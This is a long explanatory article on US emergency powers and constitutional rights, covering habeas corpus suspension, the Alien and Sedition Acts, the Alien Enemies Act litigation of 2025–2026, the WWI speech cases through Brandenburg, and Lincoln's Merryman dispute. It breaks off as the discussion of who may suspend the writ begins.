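# Emergency powers and constitutional rights in US history, and proposals for AI emergency measures

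## What emergency powers are, and what the US Constitution says about crises

Emergency powers are powers that a government claims, or receives from a legislature, only because of a crisis such as a war, an insurrection or an epidemic. They let officials act faster and with fewer checks than the law ordinarily allows. American officials have used them to hold people without trial, restrict speech, close businesses and seize property, and critics have answered that a crisis does not suspend the Constitution. This argument began within a decade of 1789, when the Constitution took effect. It extended to artificial intelligence in 2026, when the federal government issued orders to the AI company Anthropic, a bill in Congress proposed federal powers to order AI shutdowns, and some people called for the president to declare AI a national emergency.

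Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, counted 171 countries whose constitutions had emergency provisions by 2013, about nine in ten. These provisions set out who may declare a state of emergency, on what grounds, and what the government may then do. Most let the executive override basic rights during the emergency, including the rights to move freely, assemble and strike, and most also allow press censorship. Many let the police search homes without a warrant. Some rights usually cannot be overridden, according to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on constitution-writing. The checks on emergency powers vary considerably. In 2017 the head of state could declare an emergency under 129 of 159 such constitutions, and only 56 percent required someone else's approval.

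The US Constitution has no general emergency powers clause. It has a few provisions about particular crises, and most of them give power to Congress.

### The constitutional text on crises

The Constitution's closest equivalent to an emergency clause concerns detention. Habeas corpus is the right of a detained person to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful. As Barrett and Katyal explain in *The Suspension Clause*, the prisoner petitions a judge, the jailer must justify the imprisonment, and the judge orders a release if the justification fails. Article I of *The Constitution of the United States of America* forbids the government to suspend this right except when "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion the public Safety may require it". During a suspension, the president's subordinates can imprison people indefinitely without judicial review.

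The exception applies only when there is a rebellion or invasion and public safety requires it. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023) paraphrases public safety as a separate ground, which the wording does not support. An epidemic or a banking collapse, however severe, does not qualify. In his 1833 commentaries (available on Contextus), Supreme Court justice Joseph Story traced the narrow wording to practice in England and other countries, where governments had suspended the writ on various pretexts and some prisoners stayed in jail because officials forgot about them.

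The clause does not specify which branch may suspend the writ, but it appears in the article on Congress, and Barrett and Katyal report that most lawyers agree only Congress can. *Four Cases When the Writ of Habeas Corpus Was Suspended* (Bomboy, 2025) lists every suspension up to 2025: the Civil War, the campaign against the Ku Klux Klan in South Carolina in 1871, two Philippine provinces in 1905, and Hawaii after Pearl Harbor. In the last three cases, officials acted under statutes Congress had already passed, but in the Civil War Abraham Lincoln suspended the writ first and asked Congress afterwards.

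From January 2025 the Trump administration described illegal migration as an "invasion", one of the two conditions, along with rebellion, under which the Suspension Clause allows habeas corpus to be suspended. By April it was considering a suspension for migrants in the country without authorization. Will Scharf, then the White House staff secretary, objected in a secret memo that the clause requires an actual invasion or rebellion and that only Congress may act on it, according to *Trump administration proposed suspending habeas corpus for undocumented migrants* (Caro, 2026). Ten days after the memo, Stephen Miller, a deputy chief of staff, told reporters that suspension was "an option we're actively looking at". *Free Speech, Deportation, and the Suspension of Habeas Corpus* (Hafetz, 2026) argues that even without a formal suspension, if courts decline to review the detention of people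 held for protected speech, the practical effect is one the Constitution forbids.

Even a valid suspension of habeas corpus is narrower than a state of emergency in most other countries. It removes the court hearing on a detention, and lawyers dispute what else it does. Barrett (2014), in *Suspension and Delegation*, calls it "a temporary suspension of civil liberties". Tyler, in *Suspension as an Emergency Power*, examines whether it only removes the hearing or also widens the power to arrest. If it only removes the hearing, an arrest without legal grounds is still illegal, and the official who made it might be held responsible after the crisis. In Hawaii, the governor suspended the writ and also handed the work of the courts to the army. The Supreme Court ruled in 1946 that Congress's statute for the territory had not authorized military tribunals to replace civilian courts.

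The remaining provisions mostly divide defense powers between Congress and the president. Congress declares war, raises armies, and may "provide for calling forth the Militia" to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. It may not fund the army for more than two years at a time, even in wartime. The president commands the armed forces, including the militia once it is in federal service, and may call Congress into session "on extraordinary Occasions". The Cato Institute's *Emergency Powers*, a chapter in its 2022 policy handbook, argues that a president who could already deal with any crisis alone would not need the power to convene Congress. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a president might have some power to act alone and still need Congress for money.

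A state may not keep troops in peacetime or go to war without the consent of Congress, unless it has actually been invaded or is "in such imminent Danger as will not admit of delay". In those emergencies the prohibition does not apply, and the state needs no advance approval. The federal government must protect every state against invasion and, if the state's legislature or governor asks, against "domestic Violence", meaning riot or uprising.

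Two of the amendments that protect rights also mention war. Under the Third Amendment, the government needs a homeowner's consent to lodge soldiers in a house in peacetime, but in wartime it needs only a law prescribing how. The Fifth Amendment requires a grand jury, a panel of citizens, to approve serious criminal charges, except for members of the militia "in actual service in time of War or public danger". The First Amendment has no such exception for speech and the press. One can fairly infer that the drafters knew how to write a wartime exception and left it out elsewhere. However, several rights are worded flexibly. The Fourth Amendment, for example, bars "unreasonable" searches, and a search that is unreasonable on an ordinary day may be reasonable during a bomb threat.

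Canaparo and Larkin, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, count at least ten provisions in the Constitution that anticipate emergencies, and conclude that the drafters deliberately left out a general emergency clause. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees. Goitein, a liberal lawyer at the Brennan Center, broadly agrees too. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), she argues that the president's emergency powers come primarily from Congress and do not override constitutional rights. Their agreement carries some weight because their politics differ. But presidents have increasingly claimed inherent powers to act in a crisis, and Goitein concedes that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on whether such powers exist or how far they reach.

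American presidents have many emergency powers, but these are in ordinary legislation, and Bjørnskov and Voigt counted only powers in constitutions. Goitein counts 137 provisions that a president can unlock by declaring a national emergency. Laws that are dormant until such a declaration are called standby statutes.

### Lawful powers, violated rights and extra-legal action

People often use "emergency powers" for three quite different situations.

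In the simplest case, the law grants a power and officials stay within it. Canaparo and Larkin's example is the Whiskey Rebellion, an armed revolt against a federal tax in western Pennsylvania. In 1792 Congress had authorized the president to call out the militia against resistance too strong for the courts and marshals. The president first had to try to end the trouble peacefully and had to obtain a federal judge's certificate that local law enforcement could not cope. The authority lapsed after two years. George Washington met the conditions and called out the militia in 1794, so his use of this extraordinary power was lawful.

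Some emergency measures follow a statute but still violate a constitutional right. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury used a statute on economic emergencies to freeze the assets of Americans it linked to terrorism. One of them, Garad Jama, ran a money-wiring business in Minneapolis and could not pay rent or buy groceries. He sued, and after about nine months the government withdrew its designation of him for lack of evidence. In two other post-2001 cases that the Cato Institute describes, federal courts ruled that the Treasury had violated due process by refusing the targets any access to the record behind the freeze. The courts based these rulings on how officials had used the power, not on whether the president may freeze assets in an emergency.

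Extra-legal action is official action taken without legal authority, or against the law, that its defenders justify by necessity. Goitein lists the warrantless wiretapping that George W. Bush authorized after 2001 among the illegal acts of wartime presidents. Officials nearly always claim some legal authority for what they do, even if only an implied one, so whether an act was extra-legal is often disputed. Lincoln's first suspension of habeas corpus is the standard example, and lawyers still argue about it.

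The distinction determines what a critic has to prove. A critic of a measure that appears lawful must show that it violated a right, and winning may leave the statute intact for the next crisis. A critic of extra-legal action only has to show that no law authorized it, even if it violated no individual right. For example, a president who spends money that Congress refused to appropriate may break the law without harming anyone's liberty.

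### How a court tests a restriction on rights

Few constitutional rights are absolute, even outside emergencies. Courts apply tests to restrictions that people challenge, and the two that matter most for emergency measures are strict scrutiny and due process.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test American judges use. It applies when the government restricts speech because of its content, classifies people by race, or burdens certain other fundamental rights. The government must show that it is pursuing a compelling interest and that the measure is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts little more than necessary and no milder measure would work. Most economic regulation faces a far easier test, which requires only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

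Suppose a river is flooding a town and the mayor bans all public criticism of the evacuation order. Saving lives is a compelling interest, and the danger is real. The ban still fails because it is not narrowly tailored. It silences people who aren't obstructing anyone, and the mayor could have broadcast corrections instead. An order clearing everyone off the levee, including protesters, applies regardless of what anyone is saying, so it faces a less demanding test and would very likely be upheld.

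The Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth, which binds the states, forbid depriving a person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Officials may take liberty and property, but they must give the person notice and a fair hearing. To decide how much procedure is required, courts usually follow *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest in acting quickly or cheaply. The Fifth Amendment separately requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use.

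The government must normally offer a hearing before it takes someone's property, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld a city ordinance that let inspectors seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the inspectors were wrong. The ruling would have been hard to defend without that later hearing.

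The government can therefore use the fact of an emergency in several ways under these tests. The emergency may satisfy a condition in a statute, such as the existence of an "invasion". It may make the government's interest compelling, or explain why a milder measure would have come too late. It may also excuse a delayed hearing. A judge can accept any of these arguments without holding that the right has lapsed.

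Much then depends on who establishes the fact. Judicial deference is a court's acceptance of the government's judgment of facts or necessity without full checking, and courts have historically been reluctant to second-guess a president who declares an emergency. In 2025 President Trump invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, on the ground that the gang had invaded the country. Goitein reports that several courts concluded they could interpret the word "invasion" but had to accept the president's account of events. But in October 2025 a federal judge in Oregon, applying a deferential standard, blocked the deployment of National Guard troops to Portland and wrote that deference did not mean "ignoring the facts on the ground". If a court accepts the government's account of the danger without checking it, strict scrutiny loses much of its force, because the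 challenger can no longer dispute the compelling interest and can only argue about tailoring, which itself depends on how bad the danger was.

### The claim, and five questions for any emergency measure

Critics of emergency measures commonly argue that a crisis does not justify suspending constitutional rights. The weakest version of this claim is that officials still need legal authority in an emergency, and their measures must still pass the usual legal tests, which treat the danger as one of the facts. A stronger version is that judges should give the government no extra trust in a crisis, or should even demand more proof than usual, because fear leads to mistakes. The strongest is that no danger, however grave, can justify setting a right aside. That version is wrong about American law for at least one right, since the Suspension Clause allows habeas corpus to be suspended. It may still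 be a sound moral position, and people who disagree about the law often turn out to be disagreeing about whether it is.

Bjørnskov and Voigt put six questions to any emergency clause, among them who may declare the emergency, who may end it, and who monitors the legality of what the government does in between. For measures that officials have actually taken or proposed, five questions do similar work:

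- What danger did officials claim, and was it already under way or only a forecast?
- On what evidence did they claim it, and did anyone outside the government get to examine that evidence?
- Under what authority did they act? It may be a clause, a statute or an alleged inherent power. It may also be nothing formal at all, as with informal pressure, where official requests or threats produce compliance without a legal order.
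- What review and what time limit applied? A ruling that comes after the detainees have gone home is worth less to them than one that comes in the first week. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, forces a second look even if nobody sues.
- How did it end: by court order, by expiry, by the government's own choice, or not at all? Critics who speak of a ratchet claim that powers taken in a crisis tend to outlast it, and the only way to check that claim is to follow each power past the end of its emergency.

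## The Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798 and the speech prosecutions of the First World War

Congress first restricted speech in the name of a crisis in 1798, when the country faced a real threat from France at sea. Britain and revolutionary France were at war, and the French government saw America's 1794 treaty with Britain as a betrayal. French ships seized more than 300 American merchant vessels in about a year. When President John Adams sent envoys to Paris, agents of the French foreign minister demanded a bribe and a large loan before talks could begin. Adams gave Congress the envoys' dispatches in April 1798, and the public clamored for war. Congress set up a navy department and let American warships capture armed French ones, though neither country declared war. Historians call the two years of fighting that followed the Quasi-War.

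Adams's party, the Federalists, controlled both houses of Congress. The opposition Democratic-Republicans (Republicans for short, though unrelated to today's party) followed Vice President Thomas Jefferson and had cheered the French Revolution. Many Federalists believed that Republicans would help a French invader. They also knew that Irish and French immigrants tended to vote Republican.

### The four acts

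Congress passed four laws in under four weeks. The Naturalization Act required immigrants to live in the country for fourteen years before becoming citizens, up from five. Most historians think its main purpose was to reduce the number of Republican voters, and a Republican Congress repealed it in 1802.

The Alien Friends Act let the president deport any foreigner he judged dangerous, in peace or war, without a hearing. It lapsed after two years. Adams never deported anyone under it, although some French residents left the country because they feared he would deport them.

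The Alien Enemies Act applied only in wartime or during an invasion. It let the president detain and remove nationals of the hostile country, and it had no expiry date.

The Sedition Act made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, either house of Congress or the president, with intent to bring them into contempt or stir up hatred against them. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. The law did not protect the vice president, Thomas Jefferson.

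On paper the Sedition Act was milder than the English law of seditious libel. It made truth a defense, which English law did not, and it let the jury decide whether the words were criminal, a power English juries had gained only in 1792. The act expired on March 3, 1801, the last day of Adams's term.

### The trial of Matthew Lyon

Matthew Lyon, an Irish-born Republican congressman from Vermont, was among the first people tried under the Sedition Act. Federalists already loathed him because he had spat in a Federalist colleague's face on the House floor. Before the act passed, Lyon wrote a letter to a Vermont newspaper accusing Adams of "ridiculous pomp, foolish adulation, and selfish avarice", and the paper printed it two weeks after the act's passage. He had also published a letter from the poet Joel Barlow suggesting that Congress should have sent Adams to a madhouse.

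At the trial in October 1798, Lyon argued that the act was unconstitutional. The presiding judge, Supreme Court justice William Paterson, told the jurors not to consider that question. Lyon then tried truth as a defense, asking Paterson whether he had dined with the president and seen the pomp. Paterson replied that he had dined there but had seen only plainness and simplicity.

The exchange shows the weakness of the truth defense, because nobody can prove in court that a president is pompous. The statute targeted false statements of fact, but the prosecutors used it against opinions. The jury convicted Lyon after about an hour, and Paterson sentenced him to four months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

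While Lyon was in jail, Adams wrote to his secretary of war that there was "no more prospect of seeing a French army here than there is in Heaven". Vermont voters re-elected Lyon from his cell by a wide margin. House Federalists tried to expel him but fell short of the required two-thirds vote. When the presidential election of 1800 ended in a tie and went to the House, Lyon cast Vermont's vote for Jefferson.

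Older histories give about 25 arrests under the Sedition Act, some 15 indictments and 10 convictions. The historian Wendell Bird has since found dozens more cases in court records. The defendants were critics of the Federalists, including editors of the leading Republican newspapers, but not all were editors. The court fined Luther Baldwin, a Newark man who had been drinking, for joking that he wouldn't mind if a cannon salute hit the president in the backside.

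### The Federalist defense and Madison's answer

Federalists thought the Sedition Act was consistent with the First Amendment. They took the amendment's meaning from English law, where freedom of the press meant freedom from prior restraint (government orders stopping speech before publication). A printer could therefore publish what he liked but be tried for it afterward. They also argued that any government must be able to protect itself against lies that could bring it down, especially with a foreign enemy offshore, and that honest critics had nothing to fear because the Act allowed truth as a defense.

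Jefferson and James Madison opposed the acts through state legislatures because Federalists controlled Congress and the federal courts. Jefferson secretly drafted the resolutions that Kentucky adopted in November 1798, and Madison drafted those that Virginia adopted in December. Both men argued that the federal government had only the powers the states had given it, that none of these covered the press, and that the First Amendment expressly denied it any power over the press. They also objected that the Alien Friends Act made the president accuser, judge and jury. Kentucky declared the acts void and in 1799 added that states could nullify unconstitutional federal laws. No other state joined Kentucky and Virginia, and several replied that it was the courts' job to decide whether federal laws were constitutional.

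Madison made the argument more fully in his Report of 1800, which the Virginia legislature adopted that January. He wrote that it would be a "mockery" to forbid laws that prevent publication while allowing laws that punish it, since punishment has the same effect. He also argued that the English definition of press freedom did not suit America. In England, Parliament was supreme and the press needed protection only from the king, but in America the people were sovereign, so the press had to be free of the legislature too.

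He also argued that the defense of truth offered little protection, because political criticism consists mostly of opinions and inferences that nobody can prove. Even for plain facts, proving every detail in court would be so burdensome that it would silence people. His last major argument was that the act, which covered the 1800 campaign, shielded officeholders from criticism but left their challengers exposed.

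Madison accepted that governments could restrain alien enemies, as the law of war had long allowed, but he distinguished them from citizens of friendly countries. His argument against the Sedition Act has held up well, unlike the states' remedy. South Carolina cited the Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions in 1832 when it declared federal tariffs void, and Madison, by then in his eighties, denied that they supported it.

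The Sedition Act expired on schedule. Federalists tried to renew it in the last weeks of Adams's term, but the House narrowly refused. Jefferson pardoned those convicted under it and returned their fines where he could. In 1840 Congress repaid Lyon's fine, with interest, to his heirs. But Jefferson objected chiefly to federal control of the press, and as president he privately encouraged a few prosecutions of hostile editors in state courts.

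The Supreme Court never heard a challenge to the Sedition Act while it was in force, but individual justices, including Paterson, enforced it in the trials they ran. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official's libel suit against the newspaper, Justice William Brennan wrote that the attack on the act had "carried the day in the court of history". The Court ruled that a public official who sues over criticism of his official conduct must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Brennan's remark was not a formal ruling on the act, which had lapsed 163 years earlier, but no court would now uphold it.

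### The Alien Enemies Act from 1812 to 2025

The Alien Enemies Act is the only one of the four acts still in force. The president may use it during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" (quoted on the Constitutional Accountability Center's case page for *W.M.M. v. Trump*). Before 2025, presidents had used it in three declared wars. In the War of 1812, British subjects had to report to federal marshals, and many had to move away from the coast. In the First World War, Woodrow Wilson's administration registered German men and interned about 2,000 people. In the Second World War, the government interned about 31,000 Japanese, German and Italian nationals and their family members under the act. The much larger removal of Japanese Americans, most of them US citizens, was carried out under a separate executive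 order.

In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the government could deport a German under the Alien Enemies Act three years after Germany surrendered. The majority held that the president and Congress, not judges, decide when a war is over. It left courts only a small role, such as interpreting the statute and checking that the person was an enemy national.

On March 14, 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, although the United States was not at war with Venezuela. He declared that the gang was carrying out an invasion and "irregular warfare" at the direction of the Venezuelan government, and he made its Venezuelan members aged 14 or over immediately removable unless they were U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents. The law professor Steve Vladeck notes in *The End of the Alien Enemies* that the administration's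 own intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis for the declaration. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, which argues against the proclamation, presidents had previously always invoked the act against all citizens of an enemy country, not a subset of them.

The government began flying people out the next day, before they had any chance to contest the claim that they were gang members. Judge James Boasberg, in Washington, held an emergency hearing over Zoom on a Saturday evening. He told government lawyers that any plane carrying the men "needs to be returned to the United States", according to an account from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents the men (Ansari and Meraji, 2026, *Will Trump Administration Officials Be Held Accountable for Defying a Court Order?*). The planes went on to El Salvador, where 137 Venezuelans spent four months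 in prison. Their lawyers say guards regularly beat them. El Salvador later released them to Venezuela.

On April 7 the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders by 5 to 4, holding that each detainee had to file for habeas corpus in the district where the government held him. It also held that the government must notify detainees early enough for them to file before they are removed. On April 18, lawyers for Venezuelans in northern Texas asked for emergency protection because they believed removals were about to start. The justices blocked the removals shortly before 1 a.m. on April 19, with two dissents.

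The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered whether a gang's crimes can count as an invasion. In September 2025 a three-judge panel found that the government's own facts did not amount to an invasion or a predatory incursion, as Kudrin and Thomas (2025) reported in *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*. The same panel accepted the government's procedure for notifying detainees. The administration asked the full Fifth Circuit, rather than the Supreme Court, to review the case. The court agreed to rehear it, which set aside the panel's ruling.

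While that rehearing was pending, the government deported all three named plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. On August 13, 2026, the full court dismissed the case as moot. In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) called the deportations "unobjectionable" because the Supreme Court had expressly allowed the government to use other laws. Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but would have ruled for the president because, in his view, judges must defer when a president declares an invasion. If Ho is right, the condition in the statute hardly limits the president, since the president decides whether it is met.

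Vladeck considers the dismissal a practical defeat for the administration. He knows of no removal under the act since March 15, 2025, and he thinks the government let the case become moot because it expected to lose on the merits. That is an inference about motive, but the choice of court supports it, since a government that is losing but confident of its case normally wants the Supreme Court to hear it soon. But the dismissal also leaves no binding ruling that the proclamation was unlawful, and a president could rely on it again.

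The same thing may be happening in California, where a detained Venezuelan filed a proposed class action, *Arevalo Millan v. Trump*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. *DOJ Drops Appeal of Injunction Blocking Alien Enemies Act Deportations* (Laila, 2026), an item on the right-wing site the Gateway Pundit, reports that the Justice Department moved on November 9, 2026 to drop its appeal against an injunction in that case.

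Two disputes from the March 2025 flights were still open in early December 2026. In February, Boasberg ordered the administration to arrange and pay for some of the men to return so that they could contest their removal. Appeals judges in Washington seemed split on that order at a hearing on September 25, as the Associated Press reported in *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* (2026). One judge suggested that habeas corpus could give the men only release from prison.

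The other dispute is whether officials committed criminal contempt by defying Boasberg. The administration says it complied with his order. A three-judge panel told him in April 2026 to end his inquiry, but the full court reheard the question on September 29, and its judges often sounded skeptical of the government, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). News outlets had reported no ruling on either appeal. The Supreme Court has agreed to review a different Trump proclamation, which declares an invasion at the border and restricts asylum, according to Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border*. That case could show how far the justices will check a president's use of the word "invasion."

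### The Espionage Act and the Sedition Act of 1918

After 1801 Congress passed no general law against sedition for more than a century. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917. Again, some of the danger was real. German agents had blown up a munitions depot in New York Harbor the year before, and more than 300,000 men would evade the draft. Congress refused Wilson's request for power to censor the press, but in June it passed the Espionage Act, which punished speech after the fact. The act made it a crime in wartime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to make false statements intended to hinder the armed forces, to try to cause disloyalty or refusal of duty among troops, or to obstruct recruiting. It also let the postmaster general refuse to carry material that violated it, and he used this power against dozens of socialist papers.

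Many federal prosecutors thought the Espionage Act of 1917 was too narrow, and in May 1918 Congress added the Sedition Act. It covered "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the form of government, the Constitution, the flag or the military. Truth was no defense for most of these offenses, and in that respect the law was harsher than the Sedition Act of 1798.

The government prosecuted about 2,000 people under the two laws, and courts convicted roughly half of them. Robert Goldstein, a film producer, received a ten-year sentence for *The Spirit of '76*, a film about the American Revolution that showed British soldiers committing atrocities. Britain was now an ally, and the judge thought the film might weaken support for the war. Rose Pastor Stokes, a socialist, also received ten years, for writing in a letter to a newspaper that the government was for the profiteers. An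 appeals court later threw out her conviction.

The first wartime speech case to reach the Supreme Court was that of Charles Schenck, an official of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia. His group had printed about 15,000 leaflets and mailed many of them to men the army had called up. The leaflet described the draft as a form of slavery that the Thirteenth Amendment forbade and urged readers to assert their rights, for example by petitioning for repeal. The prosecution did not show that the leaflet had persuaded anyone to refuse service.

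In March 1919 a unanimous Court upheld Schenck's conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that free speech would not protect a man "falsely shouting fire in a theatre". Holmes's test was whether the words, in their circumstances, created a "clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress had a right to prevent. He said that many things a person may say in peacetime become punishable in wartime.

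The Supreme Court did not apply its "clear and present danger" test strictly. A week after announcing it in *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the same justices unanimously upheld a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, who had won about 900,000 votes as the Socialist candidate for president in 1912. In a long speech in Canton, Ohio, mostly about socialism, Debs had praised people in prison for opposing the draft and told his audience that they were fit for something better than "slavery and cannon fodder". Justice Holmes wrote that it was enough that the jury could find that the speech had a natural tendency to obstruct recruiting and that Debs intended this. He did not discuss whether any danger was present. Debs ran again from prison in 1920 and won more than 900,000 votes. President Wilson refused to release him, but President Warren Harding freed him in December 1921, three years after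 the war ended.

By November 1919 Holmes had changed his approach. Jacob Abrams and other Russian immigrants had thrown leaflets from a window in New York, condemning the dispatch of American troops to Russia and calling for a general strike. Abrams and two others were sentenced to 20 years in prison. The Court upheld the convictions by 7 to 2, and Holmes dissented, joined by Louis Brandeis. He wrote that nobody could suppose that a "silly leaflet by an unknown man" posed an immediate danger. He argued that the Constitution is an experiment, that people reach the truth through "free trade in ideas", and that the government may therefore punish only speech that threatens immediate harm. The government's lawyers had argued that the First Amendment left the old law of seditious libel in place. Holmes answered that the nation had shown its repentance for the Sedition Act of 1798 by repaying the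 fines.

Holmes always maintained that he had decided *Schenck* correctly. Scholars still argue about whether his dissent in *Abrams* was a change of mind or a stricter reading of the same test, and his *Debs* opinion makes the second view hard to defend.

### From "clear and present danger" to *Brandenburg*

The Court took fifty years to adopt something like the dissent's position. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), it upheld a socialist's conviction for publishing a manifesto that called for revolution. The majority reasoned that a state could punish such speech before the danger became immediate. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Brandeis argued in a separate opinion that a state may suppress speech only if the danger is serious and so near that there is no time to answer with more speech.

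During the Cold War, the Court made the test less protective of speech. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951) it upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. The lead opinion adopted a formula from the appeals judge Learned Hand, under which judges weigh the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", against the loss of free speech. In effect, judges multiply the size of a harm by its probability. A one percent chance of a disaster counts the same as a certain harm one hundredth as large, and the danger no longer needs to be near. If the feared harm is large enough, as the fall of the government surely is, almost any probability can justify restricting speech.

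The Court abandoned this in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television crew to a rally where he talked of possible "revengeance" against the government. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence for political ends. The Court unanimously reversed the conviction and overruled *Whitney*. Under its test, the government may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. A grave but distant harm is therefore not enough. Debs would clearly win under this rule, and Schenck probably would, since his leaflet urged no immediate act.

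The Supreme Court decided *Brandenburg* during the Vietnam War and made no exception for wartime. But it has never had to apply the ruling in a war on the scale of the First World War, and the earlier cases are a reason for caution about how firmly judges would hold to it.

### Vague offenses, partisan enforcement and time limits

In both episodes the offense was worded so loosely that prosecutors, judges and juries in a frightened country decided which speech was criminal. "Contempt" and "disloyal" have no fixed meaning, and jurors inferred intent from opinions they disliked. In July 1917 Learned Hand, then a trial judge, read the Espionage Act more narrowly. He ruled that it reached only direct incitement to break the law, so the postmaster general could not bar *The Masses*, a radical magazine, from the mail. An appeals court overturned the ruling within months. The 1798 law allowed truth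 as a defense and gave the jury a role in judging the case, but neither safeguard saved Lyon from conviction. Courts eventually protected speakers with a test whose elements a judge can check, such as whether the harm was imminent.

Enforcement was partisan in both cases. The Federalists prosecuted supporters of the other major party shortly before an election, and voters could punish them for it. Wilson's government mostly prosecuted socialists, radical unionists and immigrants. Theodore Roosevelt, a former Republican president, attacked Wilson's conduct of the war throughout 1918 without being charged. Elections correct the abuse of an emergency power only when its targets are numerous enough to win, and the Socialists had no prospect of winning power as Jefferson had in 1800.

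The laws also differed in how long they lasted. The 1798 Sedition Act had a fixed expiration date, so it ended without a repeal when Congress did not renew it. The date served the Federalists' interests, since it kept the law out of a Republican successor's hands, but it still worked as a sunset clause should. Congress repealed the 1918 Sedition Act about two years after the armistice but left the Espionage Act in place. The Espionage Act's speech provisions apply only in wartime, but its provisions on defense secrets apply at all times. The government has since used the secrecy provisions against people who leaked to the press, from Daniel Ellsberg, who released the Pentagon Papers in 1971, to Edward Snowden. The Alien Enemies Act depends on a condition rather than a date, and the *Ludecke* decision and the 2025 proclamation show how broadly a president can interpret such a condition.

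## Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus and the Milligan case

Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus when eleven states were in open rebellion or about to join it, the emergency that best fits the words of the Suspension Clause.

Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter, in Charleston harbor, on April 12, 1861. Lincoln had been president for less than six weeks, and Congress was not in session. On April 15 he called out 75,000 militia and summoned Congress to meet on July 4. Troops bound for Washington had to cross Maryland, a slave state where many people favored secession. On April 19 a mob in Baltimore attacked a Massachusetts regiment as it changed trains, and local officials then had the railroad bridges north of the city burned. Williams's *Habeas Corpus* describes how, for several days, Washington had no telegraph link to the North and little mail, and troops stopped arriving.

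On April 25 Lincoln wrote to General Winfield Scott, who commanded the army, about the Maryland legislature, which might vote to arm the state against the Union. If it did, Scott was to stop it by any means necessary, including bombarding cities and, "in the extremest necessity", suspending habeas corpus. Lincoln apparently thought suspension was the more serious step. Two days later he authorized Scott to suspend the writ along the military line between Philadelphia and Washington, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte Merryman and Debates on Civil Liberties During the Civil War* (2007). The first relief regiments had reached the capital by then, but the railroad through Baltimore was still cut. Lincoln did not announce the order publicly.

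### The arrest of John Merryman

At two in the morning on May 25, soldiers took John Merryman, a wealthy farmer and militia officer, from his bed and locked him in Fort McHenry in Baltimore. The army suspected him of helping to burn the bridges. His lawyer petitioned Roger Taney, the chief justice, who also heard federal cases in Maryland. Taney ordered the fort's commander, General George Cadwalader, to bring Merryman to a Baltimore courtroom on May 27.

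Cadwalader sent a colonel with a letter instead. It accused Merryman of treason in general terms, said that the president had authorized Cadwalader to suspend the writ, and asked for time to get instructions. Taney ordered a marshal to seize Cadwalader for contempt of court. The next day the marshal reported that nobody had let him through the gate. Taney told him that he could lawfully raise a posse, but excused him from trying because the garrison was plainly stronger.

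Taney then filed an opinion in the Maryland circuit court, *Ex parte Merryman*, ruling that only Congress can suspend the writ and that Merryman was entitled to go free. He wrote that he had met "a force too strong for me to overcome", and he sent the papers to Lincoln. Magness describes Lincoln's response as "essentially ignoring the Chief Justice", and the administration never followed the ruling. The army handed Merryman to the civil authorities in July. A grand jury indicted him for treason and a court released him on bail, but prosecutors never brought him to trial.

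Lawyers often cite *Ex parte Merryman* as the classic example of a president defying a court. Kleinman (2026), in *Ex parte Merryman Revisited*, disagrees, and blames the case's reputation partly on unclear procedure and partly on Taney's embellishments. The record gives him some support. Taney ordered General Cadwalader to produce Merryman, but he never ordered Merryman's release or ordered Lincoln to do anything. Still, Cadwalader disobeyed the writ on Lincoln's authority, and Lincoln did not withdraw that authority after he learned how the general had used it.

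The Federal Judicial Center notes that many Unionists distrusted Taney because he had written the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which held that Black Americans had no rights that white people were bound to respect. But Benjamin Curtis, who had dissented in *Dred Scott* and then left the Court, also accused Lincoln of exceeding his powers in a pamphlet published in 1862.

### Who may suspend the writ

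Because the Suspension Clause names no branch, Taney and Lincoln both had to argue from its setting, its history and its purpose.

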